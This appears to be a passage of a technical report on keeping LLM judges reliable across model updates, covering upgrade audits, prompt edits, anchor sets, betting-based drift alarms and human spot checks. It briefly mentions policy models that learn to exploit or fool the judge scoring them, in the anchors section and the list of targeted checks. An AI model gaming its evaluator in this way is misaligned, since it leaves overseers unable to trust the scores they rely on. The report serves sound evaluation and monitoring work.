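Fitting the best straight line to 220 proposals only slightly reduced how much the difference between old and new scores varied from proposal to proposal. The standard deviation fell from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

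The leftover differences have different causes for Gemma and Qwen. Two measurements of each proposal's gap correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of Qwen's leftover variation was therefore noise between calls, which averaging repeated scores would reduce. Gemma's was mostly a real change in how the judge scored particular proposals, which only rescoring could recover.

Gemma 4 also scored the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the top third 0.43 higher. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as the clearest sign that the two judges rank proposals differently. It rules out a constant shift, but a judge that simply used more of the scale would produce the same pattern without changing the order of any two proposals. The failure of the straight-line fit is better evidence that the ranking changed.

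Even the average gap is hard to correct with the wrong calibration items. A line fitted to 24 anchors changed Qwen's average gap on other proposals from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, such a line increased the gap from 0.06 to 0.74, partly because Gemma 3 had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to fit a slope. A typical fit to 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool removed 76% of Qwen's average gap, but even with 80 proposals, a typical fit removed only 25% of Gemma's. A calibration set should therefore resemble the outputs that the team actually scores, unlike a set of deliberately clean and flawed items.

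### An audit of about 200 calls

Before a new judge scores anything important, Zhang and Yang propose testing it on a few dozen anchors from the same kind of task, including some that are known to be good and some that are known to be bad. Both versions score each anchor several times. The team then asks, in this order:

1. **Do the scores still discriminate?** If more than half of the anchors get the same score, or the clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, the team doesn't deploy the new judge.
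2. **Has the order changed?** The team compares the rank correlation between the two versions with each version's correlation with itself on repeated runs. If the first is lower than both of the others, the team rescores its items or keeps the old judge.
3. **Has only the origin moved?** If the two versions fall on different sides of the pass mark for more than 10% of anchors, the team calibrates.

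The order matters because calibration is pointless when the scores no longer discriminate, and it can't undo a change in ranking.

Zhang and Yang tested the audit on two models that had played no part in its design, running pinned snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the 48 anchors. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations but still separated clean proposals from flawed ones very well. The two versions gave different pass/fail results on 12.5% of anchors, so the audit recommended calibration. The researchers then scored 220 more proposals with both versions. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations, larger than the anchors had indicated, and pass/fail results differed on 33% of proposals. Calibration on the anchors reduced that to 19%.

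This test left out the second step. The thresholds the researchers had fixed in advance covered only discrimination and the pass mark. In single runs on the anchors, the two GPT versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, while each correlated with itself at 0.89 or higher. The second step as written would have required the team to rescore. The switch to Qwen, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of origin, also fails this step. Almost any replacement would fail such a strict condition, so a team should decide beforehand how much extra reordering it can accept. The extra reordering was modest for GPT-5.5, with about 27% of the top 30% changing with the new version, against 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5 itself.

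A second test compared a cheaper DeepSeek model with a stronger one. The stronger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and the audit again recommended calibration, but the researchers didn't check this on a larger pool.

The audit's thresholds are also conventions, which Zhang and Yang formalized after they had seen most of their data. About 24 anchors gave a stable result for judges that worked well, provided the sample always included both clean and flawed items. Results close to a threshold need more anchors, because small samples of the GPT anchors gave the same result as the full set only about 70% of the time. The gap between clean and flawed anchors was also unreliable as the only test of discrimination. When the researchers resampled the anchors, it detected the Mistral failure in only 51% of draws, while the share of identical scores was far over its limit. A team also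 has to repeat the audit for each task, because Mistral 3.2 failed on proposals but worked on code.

Switching to another company's model is usually more disruptive than upgrading within a family. Zhang and Yang compared 12 cross-company pairs among their six open models. Between 40% and 77% of the top-scoring 30% changed, and the average score moved by as much as 1.6 standard deviations.

### Whether newer judges agree better with people

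The audit mainly compares the new judge with the old one, whereas validation compares a judge with people. Sunkavalli's study compared judges with people across five version changes, using Brazilian practice essays with human scores. It measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Change of judge | Average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human scores |
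|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 45 higher | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 133 lower | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 19 lower | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | 125 higher | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 71 lower | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Every change of judge model moved the average score by more than chance could explain. Agreement rose twice and fell twice, though the fall for Opus was tiny, and the Llama result was unclear. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift the scores but not the agreement, and the data refuted this.

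The drop for Sonnet 4.6 looks like a roughly constant shift in scores. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.53, slightly above version 4.5's 0.51, so it ranked the essays about as well but marked them lower. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline almost entirely. Calibration helped much less with individual essays, where the typical error, averaged over all the judges, fell from 191 points to 160. Calibrating on only ten essays reduced it to 167, so most of the benefit came from very few labels.

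At a pass mark of 600, calibrating the original Nova Lite cut wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. The human scores came from online practice platforms and aren't a perfect standard, but a judge that still gets about a quarter of pass/fail decisions wrong after calibration isn't ready to make them alone.

Yang and colleagues found little benefit from most upgrades. They tested judges on LLMBar, two other sets of pairwise comparisons, and 200 graded technical answers. The judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They ran 18 tests of one model against the next on pairwise data, and only two gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed by more than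 2.2 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%) on PandaLM, a set of 894 general comparisons.

These tests could have missed small gains. Judges with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts. Two pairwise judges that are each right 75% of the time, for example, could disagree on up to half the items. A new judge can also have different biases, so a team needs to repeat its bias checks. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% from the MiniMax models.

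### Small edits to the judge prompt

Editing the judge prompt also changes how the judge scores, even if the model stays the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The first version marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format, and the other two marked none. An edit can therefore change scores this much, but eight outputs in one condition are too few to show how often that happens.

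Ordinary rewording has smaller effects, which depend on the model and the language. Sunkavalli gave the essay judges a paraphrased rubric and compared their ranking by harshness with the ranking under the original rubric. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation results, uses a judge to flag poor matches. With OpenAI's o3, changing the prompt or response format moved the area under the curve, which measures how well a judge separates good matches from bad, by about 0.04. The same kind of change made GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse at the task.

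Zhang and Yang show that the effect of rewording a prompt can depend on the model. Paraphrasing the rubric partly restored the spread of Mistral 3.2's scores on the anchors, raising their standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53. The same paraphrase barely affected the older Mistral 3.1, whose standard deviation went from 0.94 to 0.87. Testing the paraphrase only on Mistral 3.1 would have suggested that the wording didn't matter. A team that changes both the model and the prompt should therefore test the new prompt on the new model, even if the edit had little effect on the old one.

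### What to record with each score

If a score moves after an update, the team can only work out why if it knows exactly what produced each number. *MOSS* adds a record to a permanent file after every run, with the time, the identity of the judge, the average and median scores, the share of results flagged and the number of items. This is enough to notice a change in the totals. To investigate one, a team should also store, for each score:

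- the output itself, the request and the policy version that wrote it
- the model name that the team requested and, if the provider returns one, the name of the model that answered
- the platform, the API version and all settings, including those left at their defaults
- the full text of the judge prompt and rubric, or a version number that leads to it
- the judge's raw response, whether the parser could read it and what score the system assigned if it could not

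The second item would reveal a redirected request like the ones for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The last comes from a problem Yang and colleagues report in their own work. They had pairs of judges debate a verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their parser recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and the raw responses weren't saved, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from the parser.

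These records and the prompts are safest outside the provider's own tools, because a provider can shut those tools down, as OpenAI did with its stored prompts and evaluation dashboard on November 30, 2026.

### Running the two judges side by side

Both OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to test a replacement before switching. A team given 60 days' notice has about that long to run both judges, and it can never rerun the old one afterwards. It should begin by having the old judge score a fixed set of human-labelled items several times. The repeated scores show how much the old judge varies between runs on the same items, and they remain useful after the model is retired, including for continuous monitoring.

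The new judge then scores the same items and a random sample of the policy's current outputs, while the old judge's scores stay official. A small set is enough to detect a large shift in the average score. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift for Opus took about 100 essays. Changes in ranking or error rates take more items to measure.

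For a pass/fail judge, people can start by labelling only the outputs on which the two judges disagree, because the others can't affect which judge agrees with people more often. Suppose the judges disagree on 40 of 500 outputs, and people agree with the new judge on 28 of them and with the old judge on 12. The new judge's agreement rate is then higher by (28 − 12) / 500, or 3.2 percentage points. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Choosing between the judges this way takes fewer labels, but it doesn't measure either judge's error rates, since both may be wrong about the outputs on which they agree. The team therefore still needs labels from a random sample of outputs before it relies on the new judge.

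Before running the comparison, the team should write down what result would make it reject the new judge. If it rewrites the prompt to suit the new model, it has to rerun the comparison with the new wording. Zhu recommends handling prompt edits the same way, with a small trial and a condition for going back to the old version.

When the team replaces the judge model, it needs to reset any score cutoffs and start a new series of scores, because averaging scores from before and after the switch would mix two scales. To compare this month's policy with last month's, the team can have the new judge rescore a sample of last month's outputs, if the team kept them.

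## Telling a changed judge from changed outputs

When the average score falls, either the policy has got worse or the judge has become stricter, and the scores alone can't show which. Suppose 85% of a policy's outputs are good, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of good outputs and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. The judge then reports a pass rate of 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 80%. If the share of good outputs drops to 73%, the reported rate falls to 71%. It also falls to 71% if the policy stays the same but the judge starts to fail 20% of good outputs. A team that guesses wrong will either roll back a policy that hasn't got worse or ignore a real decline.

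*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes short explanations of why it recommends a title. A judge checks each explanation and returns rejected ones for revision. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting drop in the share that pass at the first attempt as a sign that the model writing them has got worse. But a stricter judge would also reject more first attempts, so the drop is weak evidence without a separate check on the judge.

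### What anchors can and can't show

An anchor set is a fixed set of outputs with human labels that the current judge rescores from time to time. Because the outputs are fixed, changes in the policy can't affect their scores. If the scores shift by more than the judge's usual variation between runs, something on the judge's side has changed, such as the model, the prompt, the settings or the parser. In the example above, the pass rate on the anchors would stay the same if the policy got worse and fall if the judge became stricter. Anchors that a team assembled for an audit before a planned switch can also be used this way, as long as the judge keeps scoring them afterwards.

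Tracking the judge's average score on the anchors helps, in addition to tracking its agreement with the labels. In Sunkavalli's essay data, comparing agreement on 20 essays would have detected the 133-point drop between two Claude Sonnet versions 77% of the time, less often than comparing average scores for the same number of essays. A change in the average also shows whether the judge became harsher or more lenient, and by how much.

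Anchors can't show when the policy has started writing outputs that the judge misreads. If a stronger policy makes subtler mistakes, or training teaches it to exploit the judge, the judge's verdicts on the old outputs stay the same, and the average score on new outputs may even rise. The fine-tuned judges that Singh and colleagues tested lost accuracy on stronger models' answers even though the judges themselves hadn't changed. Detecting this problem requires human labels on current outputs.

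### Comparing anchors with a fresh sample

To narrow down what has changed, a team therefore needs to measure both the judge's agreement with the fixed labels on the anchors and its agreement with new human labels on a fresh sample of the policy's outputs.

| | Fresh agreement held | Fresh agreement fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor agreement held** | No sign of a problem with the judge. If the average score fell, the policy has probably got worse or the requests have got harder. | The judge hasn't changed, but it misreads the new outputs, or the raters' standard has moved. |
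| **Anchor agreement fell** | The judge has changed, but mostly on items unlike the current outputs. Or the judge and the raters have both adopted a new standard, and the anchor labels are out of date. | The judge has changed in a way that affects current outputs. The outputs may have changed too. |

A drop in agreement counts only if it is larger than chance would explain. If the judge agrees with people on about 85% of 200 fresh outputs, sampling alone can move that figure by 5 points either way. Agreement can also fall because the new outputs are harder for anyone to label. To allow for this, Kong and colleagues have at least three people label each output and compare the judge with the individual raters. They investigate when the judge does worse than the average rater by more than two standard deviations, measured across the raters.

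When anchor agreement falls but fresh agreement holds, the anchors may be exaggerating the change. Zhang and Yang's Gemma judges, for example, differed nearly three times as much on the anchors as on ordinary proposals. A deliberate change of standard can produce the same pattern. When Netflix's experts revise their labelling guidelines, both the raters and the judge get the new version, so they can keep agreeing about fresh outputs while the judge disagrees with labels made under the old guidelines.

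If both figures fall and the old judge is still available, the team can have it score the fresh sample. If the old judge agrees with people as well as it used to, the change of judge explains the drop. If its agreement has fallen too, the outputs or the human standard have also changed.

### Checking whether the human standard has moved

If anchor agreement holds and fresh agreement falls, the team still has to work out whether the outputs or the raters changed. A new policy can change both. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their grading criteria in response to the outputs they see.

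To check whether the labeling standard has changed, current raters can relabel some old items, ideally mixed with new ones so the raters don't know which are which. If they mostly reproduce the old labels, the standard hasn't changed and the judge is misjudging the new outputs. If they don't, the team needs to relabel the anchors before it draws conclusions about the judge.

Educational testers have long used this check, which they call "trend scoring". NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, runs a national assessment that tracks students' performance over the years. It has current scorers rescore a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares their scores with the original ones.

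People change some labels even when their standard stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without being told that the items were repeated. One gave 61 items the same label both times, and the other 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day. The repeats barely showed this increase, since only two of them had changed to "annoying", so a small relabelling check can miss a real shift.

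The choice of old items can also make the raters' standard appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose raters whose standard hasn't changed give a different label to 10% of items on a second look, and the team picks 90 old items labelled "fail" and 10 labelled "pass" for them to relabel. On average, nine fails become passes and one pass becomes a fail, so the pass rate rises from 10% to 18% and the raters seem to have become more lenient.

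*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the usual before-and-after comparison can make scoring look more lenient, harsher or unchanged, depending only on which items the team picks. The paper recommends grouping items by their original score and, within each group, comparing how often the score changes now with how often two raters differed at the time. In the example, 10% of the fails change when rescored now and 10% would have changed if rescored then, so the standard hasn't moved. This comparison requires second labels from the original round, so a team should have two people label at least some of its anchors from the start.

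Under the rule in NCES's 2009 guide, *t statistics*, scoring stops if the average change in score divided by its standard error is above 1.5 or below −1.5. With large samples, this happens in about 15% of checks when nothing has changed, which is tolerable if a false alarm only leads to a discussion with the raters. That rate is for a single check, so repeated checks would produce more false alarms.

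### Betting on the anchors

A team that monitors a judge continuously has the same problem, because it checks the anchor scores repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with sequential testing, the branch of statistics for analyzing data as they arrive.

In Li's setup, a cheap judge scores every output from the policy, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample of them. One alarm goes off when the policy's scores fall. The strong judge also scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth output, and a separate alarm tracks those scores.

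Let $y$ be the judge's score for the anchor and $h$ its human label, both between 0 and 1. The anchor gap is

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}.$$

The gap is 0.5 if the judge matches the label and lower if the judge is harsher than the label. The baseline, $q_0$, is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. Comparing new gaps with this baseline keeps a judge that was always slightly lenient from setting off the alarm.

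The method then treats the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary bettor, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each new anchor score multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$e=1+\lambda\,(q_0-g).$$

The stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier gaps, so the bettor must choose it before seeing the new score. A cap on $\lambda$ prevents the wealth from going below zero. Another bettor uses $g-q_0$ in place of $q_0-g$ and profits if the judge becomes more lenient. (Li's text describes the two directions the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

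Suppose the baseline is 0.55, which means the original judge scored 0.10 above the human labels on average. With a fixed stake of 2, four anchors might change the first bettor's wealth like this:

| Human label | Judge's score | Gap $g$ | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1 + 2 × 0.175 = 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1 + 2 × 0.050 = 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 − 2 × 0.075 = 0.85 | 1.26 |
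| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 + 2 × 0.175 = 1.35 | 1.70 |

The judge is now about 0.16 harsher than before. If this pattern repeated, the bettor's wealth would pass 100 at the 34th anchor. Li's bettors have to work out their stakes as they go, so they would usually take longer.

If the judge scores $R$ criteria, there are $2R$ bettors, one for each direction on each criterion. The alarm goes off when any of them reaches $2R/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100.

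### Why constant checking is safe

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages $q_0$, so the average multiplier is 1 for any stake. Each bet is therefore fair, and no rule for when to stop can make the bets profitable on average.

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100, and let $p$ be the chance that this ever happens. The bettor's average final wealth is then at least 100$p$, but it can't be more than the 1 unit the bettor started with, so $p$ is at most 1%. This result is called Ville's inequality. With ten bettors, the chance that any of them ever sets off a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team looks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of betting to detect changes in how a language model behaves.

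An ordinary z-test gives no such protection. It raises an alarm when the average gap is too many standard errors from the baseline. At the usual 5% level, a single look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further look adds another chance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook on betting methods, calls these repeated looks "peeking". In a simulated school trial with no real effect, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found that 100 looks raised the false-alarm rate to 37.6%, while betting methods stayed near 2%. With unlimited data, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

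Li ran a z-test on a rolling window of anchor scores, which he describes as standard industry practice, and repeated it after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. When the judge did change, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the change. The rest came sooner than the betting method's (after a switch to a stricter prompt, typically within 138 outputs, compared with 370), but a team couldn't have told them from the false alarms.

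Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, after tuning it on 60 runs in which nothing changed. It kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected a real change of judge model in only 8% of runs.

The 10% guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Li's simulations used one stored score per judge and item, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score and the baseline was exact. Most real judges' scores vary between runs, so a baseline from a single pass will be slightly off, and over enough time a bettor could profit from that error alone. Averaging several passes over the anchors makes this less likely.

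### From an alarm to a verdict

A stricter judge also lowers the policy's scores, so it can set off both alarms. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of outputs $W$ to wait after the policy alarm before blaming the policy. The verdict is:

- **none**, if neither alarm goes off
- **judge**, if the anchor alarm goes off at any time before the policy alarm or up to $W$ outputs after it, or if it is the only alarm
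- **system** (meaning the policy), if the policy alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within $W$ outputs.

If the judge and the policy have both changed, the verdict is "judge", because a changed judge's scores are no longer good evidence about the policy. So after any "judge" verdict, the team has to fix the judge and then check the policy again.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 outputs, with any change introduced at output 300. Li repeated each condition 60 times.

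In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Li calls this a version bump, though the new judge also belongs to a different product line. It was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.072 on any criterion. The number of runs in which the method detected the change depended heavily on the anchors:

| Anchors | How often the judge scored one | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
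| 50 | Every 20th output | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8th output | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5th output | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Even with the most anchors, the alarm on HelpSteer2 typically came about 500 outputs after the change. Li's comparison with the z-test lists a 97% detection rate for the same setup, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The method never attributed the new judge's leniency to the policy, but this was partly because the policy alarm responds only to falling scores.

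Li tested a harder case by keeping the same judge model but telling it to save the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On HelpSteer2, this lowered scores on four of the five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. The policy also got worse in half of the 120 runs, and Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs. The method wrongly attributed the change to the policy in 29 runs with a guard window of 50 outputs, and in 10 runs with a window of 300. The other 110 verdicts with the 300-output window were correct. On TL;DR, the stricter prompt had a larger effect that was easier to detect, and all 120 verdicts were correct with the 300-output window.

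The method was worse at detecting a decline in the policy. In 60 runs on HelpSteer2 where only the policy got worse, it was right in 41, missed the decline in 17 and wrongly attributed it to the judge in two.

With a short guard window, the monitoring cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every output. This included about 0.125 for the cheap judge, 0.30 for the strong judge's sample of the policy's outputs, and 0.20 for the anchors. With the window of 300 that produced the 110 correct verdicts, the total was 0.68 to 0.71. A version that cost 0.21 times as much as full strong-judge scoring missed most declines in the policy. These figures exclude the cost of human labels. A team that already uses one judge to score every output would pay about 20% more to add an anchor after every fifth output.

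### Why too few anchors put the blame on the policy

A stricter judge can set off both alarms, and the verdict depends on their timing. The policy alarm gathers evidence quickly because it uses nearly a third of the policy's outputs, while the anchor alarm gets one score at a time. In the worked example, the anchor alarm needed 34 scores, which takes 170 outputs if the judge scores an anchor after every fifth output and 680 if it scores one after every twentieth. If the policy alarm goes off after 300 outputs and the guard window is 50, scoring an anchor after every fifth output leads to the right verdict, but scoring one after every twentieth leads to the wrong verdict that the policy changed.

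Li's results also show that sparse anchors can lead to the wrong explanation even when the change is obvious. He lowered all the judge's scores on HelpSteer2 by 0.25. With 200 anchors and an anchor scored after every fifth output, the anchor alarm typically took 120 outputs, and the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one scored after every twentieth output, the alarm typically took 420 outputs, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the policy in 48 of the 60 runs.

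Monitoring the policy more closely raises the share of changes wrongly blamed on it, unless the team also scores anchors more often. With the stricter prompt and an anchor scored after every fifth output, that share rose from 3% under the lightest policy monitoring to 33% under the heaviest. A longer guard window also reduces these errors, but it delays the response to a real decline. Scoring anchors more often speeds up the anchor alarm even if the anchor set stays the same size. In a smaller batch of HelpSteer2 runs with the stricter prompt and 200 anchors, the alarm typically took 830 outputs when an anchor was scored after every twentieth output and 430 when one was scored after every fifth. Each update uses only one anchor, so a larger set probably does less to speed up the alarm than to better represent the outputs the judge scores.

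### Limits of the method and of anchors

Li is the only author, and no one has reported using the method on a live system. Every simulated change was sudden and permanent, but a real policy or judge might change gradually or more than once.

The streams were also short. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that a bettor who starts long before a change will have lost much of the money by then. Li's bettors would also be slow to raise their stakes, because they base them on the whole history. One solution is to start a new bettor with fresh money at every step. This monitor no longer limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, but it can control how often false alarms occur on average. A team could instead restart Li's method every month. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the team should expect no more than about one false alarm in ten months.

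The anchor alarm responds only to the average gap on each criterion. If a new judge is harsher on good outputs and more lenient on bad ones, the two changes can cancel out. For a pass/fail judge, a team could track the two error rates separately by using one bettor for anchors that people passed and another for anchors that people failed. A change that affects only one topic, such as code, is also hard to detect because the method pools all the anchors. Splitting them by topic would help, but each bettor would then get fewer scores and take longer to raise an alarm.

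Anchors can also leak. If a new judge model was trained on the anchors and their labels, it could match the labels without being equally accurate on other outputs. Both of Li's datasets are public, so a team is better off with private anchors that never appear as examples in the judge prompt. To test for leaks, Sunkavalli gave each judge model the first 150 words of an essay and checked whether it reproduced the rest. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection, but a model may have learned from a text it can't reproduce, so passing doesn't rule out a leak.

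Even private anchors gradually stop resembling what the policy writes, and the judge's scoring of current outputs can then change while its scoring of the anchors changes little. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically but leaves open how best to do so. A cautious team can add recent outputs with new human labels while the old anchors show no sign that the judge has changed. It then has the current judge score the old and new anchors several times to set a new baseline before retiring any old ones. If the team replaced all the anchors at once after an alarm, it couldn't tell whether the judge had changed.

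## Fresh human spot checks: which outputs, how many, how often

Anchors show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it grades the policy's latest outputs correctly. To check that, people have to label some of those outputs. A random sample shows how often the judge is right, and suspicious-looking outputs that a team picks can expose mistakes the sample would probably miss.

### Drawing the sample

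The random part of the spot check should come from the outputs whose scores the team actually uses, which are the current policy's answers to current requests, generated with its usual sampling settings. If the system writes several answers and keeps the best, the team should sample from the kept answers.

A spot check can easily cover a narrower range of outputs than the judge scores. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged 480 responses from several models. The author labelled 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with it on 90%. But all 50 came from one experimental condition and one model, Claude Opus 4.7 itself. As the author acknowledges, this doesn't guarantee that the judge was accurate on the other models and conditions.

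If the judge may do worse on some kinds of request, the team can draw a separate random sample of each kind. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research integrity norms, had people label 200 responses for each of five ways of framing a request. GPT-5.5's labels matched the human majority on 91% of responses overall, but agreement was lowest on covert requests, where the annotators also agreed least with one another. To combine the samples into one overall figure, the team has to weight each sample's result by that kind of request's share of real traffic.

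Answers to the same request often share the same mistake, so a team learns less from ten labelled answers to one request than from one labelled answer to each of ten requests. Labelling one answer per request is the simplest approach.

For the targeted part, four places are worth searching:

- **The highest-scoring outputs.** Selecting on the score collects the judge's overestimates, so they are more common here than anywhere else.
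- **The largest gains.** The team compares scores on the same requests before and after a round of training. Reading outputs of this kind is how Liu and colleagues discovered that a policy had fooled their reference judge.
- **Unusual outputs.** These include very long answers, and phrases or formats that have become much more common since the last check.
- **Disagreements between judges.** A second judge, preferably from another company, scores the same outputs, and people label those on which the two differ. This can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

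The team has to analyse the random and targeted outputs separately. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 180 of 200 random outputs and on 60 of 100 targeted ones. Based on the random sample, its agreement on the policy's outputs is about 90%. Pooling the labels gives 80%, which looks like a serious decline but is lower only because the team searched for mistakes. The pooled figure would also change whenever the team searched elsewhere.

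The team can use targeted labels in an estimate only if it knows how likely each output was to be sampled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods for combining human labels with a judge's scores also assume the team chose what to label without looking at earlier labels. Some newer methods relax this assumption, but the simple formulas below still depend on it.

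### Hiding the judge's verdict

Raters who can see the judge's verdict tend to accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid annotators, who assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions significantly changed which labels people chose, and the models appeared significantly more accurate when graded against those labels.

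This bias can hide the decline that a spot check is meant to find. Suppose a judge's accuracy has fallen to 80%, and raters who see a wrong verdict accept it half the time. Measured agreement is then 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90%, and the team concludes nothing has changed.

Showing the verdict may not even save time. On the main set of quotes, annotators in the experiment averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The task was also subjective, and the bias may be weaker where the right answer is clear.

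Some researchers still show raters the judge's verdict. To reduce the workload of its five experts, *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect industrial defects, showed them the judge's score and explanation for 370 answers and asked whether they agreed. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that displaying the judge's verdict on its labelling form biased the labels towards that verdict.

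If raters label each output before they see the judge's verdict, they can use the judge's explanations without the verdict biasing their first label. After reading the judge's reasons, they can note whether they have changed their minds. The first label counts towards agreement, and any change can help improve the rubric. Raters also shouldn't know which outputs are targeted, because they will look harder for faults in an output they have been told is suspicious.

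### How many random labels

The number of labels needed depends on how small a drop in agreement the team wants to detect. The figures below assume a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

| Goal | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a drop from a known 90% to 80% | 69 |
| Detect a drop from a known 90% to 85% | 253 |
| Detect a drop from 90% to 80% when the old figure is also an estimate | 157 in each sample |
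| Detect a drop from 90% to 85% when the old figure is also an estimate | 540 in each sample |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of outputs | 299 |

With $p_0$ as the old agreement and $p_1$ as the new, the formula for a known old figure is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% targets. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the fraction is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1 = 8.3, and its square is 69. Halving the drop almost quadruples the number of labels, because the formula squares the size of the drop. The formula is approximate, and an exact test needs somewhat more labels in small samples.

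The old figure is almost always an estimate from a validation set. If that set had only 50 held-out labels, as is common, the estimate is too uncertain for the team to reach an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop, however many new outputs it labels. This is a good reason to make the original test set bigger than the first validation seems to require.

Estimating the judge's error rates takes more human labels than estimating its agreement with humans. If 10% of the policy's outputs are bad, a random sample of 200 labeled outputs includes only about 20 bad ones, so an estimate that the judge passes 20% of bad outputs could be off by about 18 points either way.

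To find more bad outputs, a team can oversample those the judge failed, as long as it weights the results. Suppose the judge failed 200 of 2,000 outputs and passed 1,800, and people label 100 from each group. They find 70 bad outputs among those the judge failed and 5 among those it passed. In the raw labels, the judge caught 70 of 75 bad outputs, or 93%. But each label from the failed group represents 2 outputs, and each label from the passed group represents 18. The full set contains about 140 bad outputs that the judge caught and 90 that it missed, so it caught about 61%. This estimate is rough, because the figure of 90 comes from extrapolating from only five outputs.

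Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure affects 1% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. When a random sample of $n$ outputs contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/$n$, so 100 clean outputs rule out only rates above roughly 3%.

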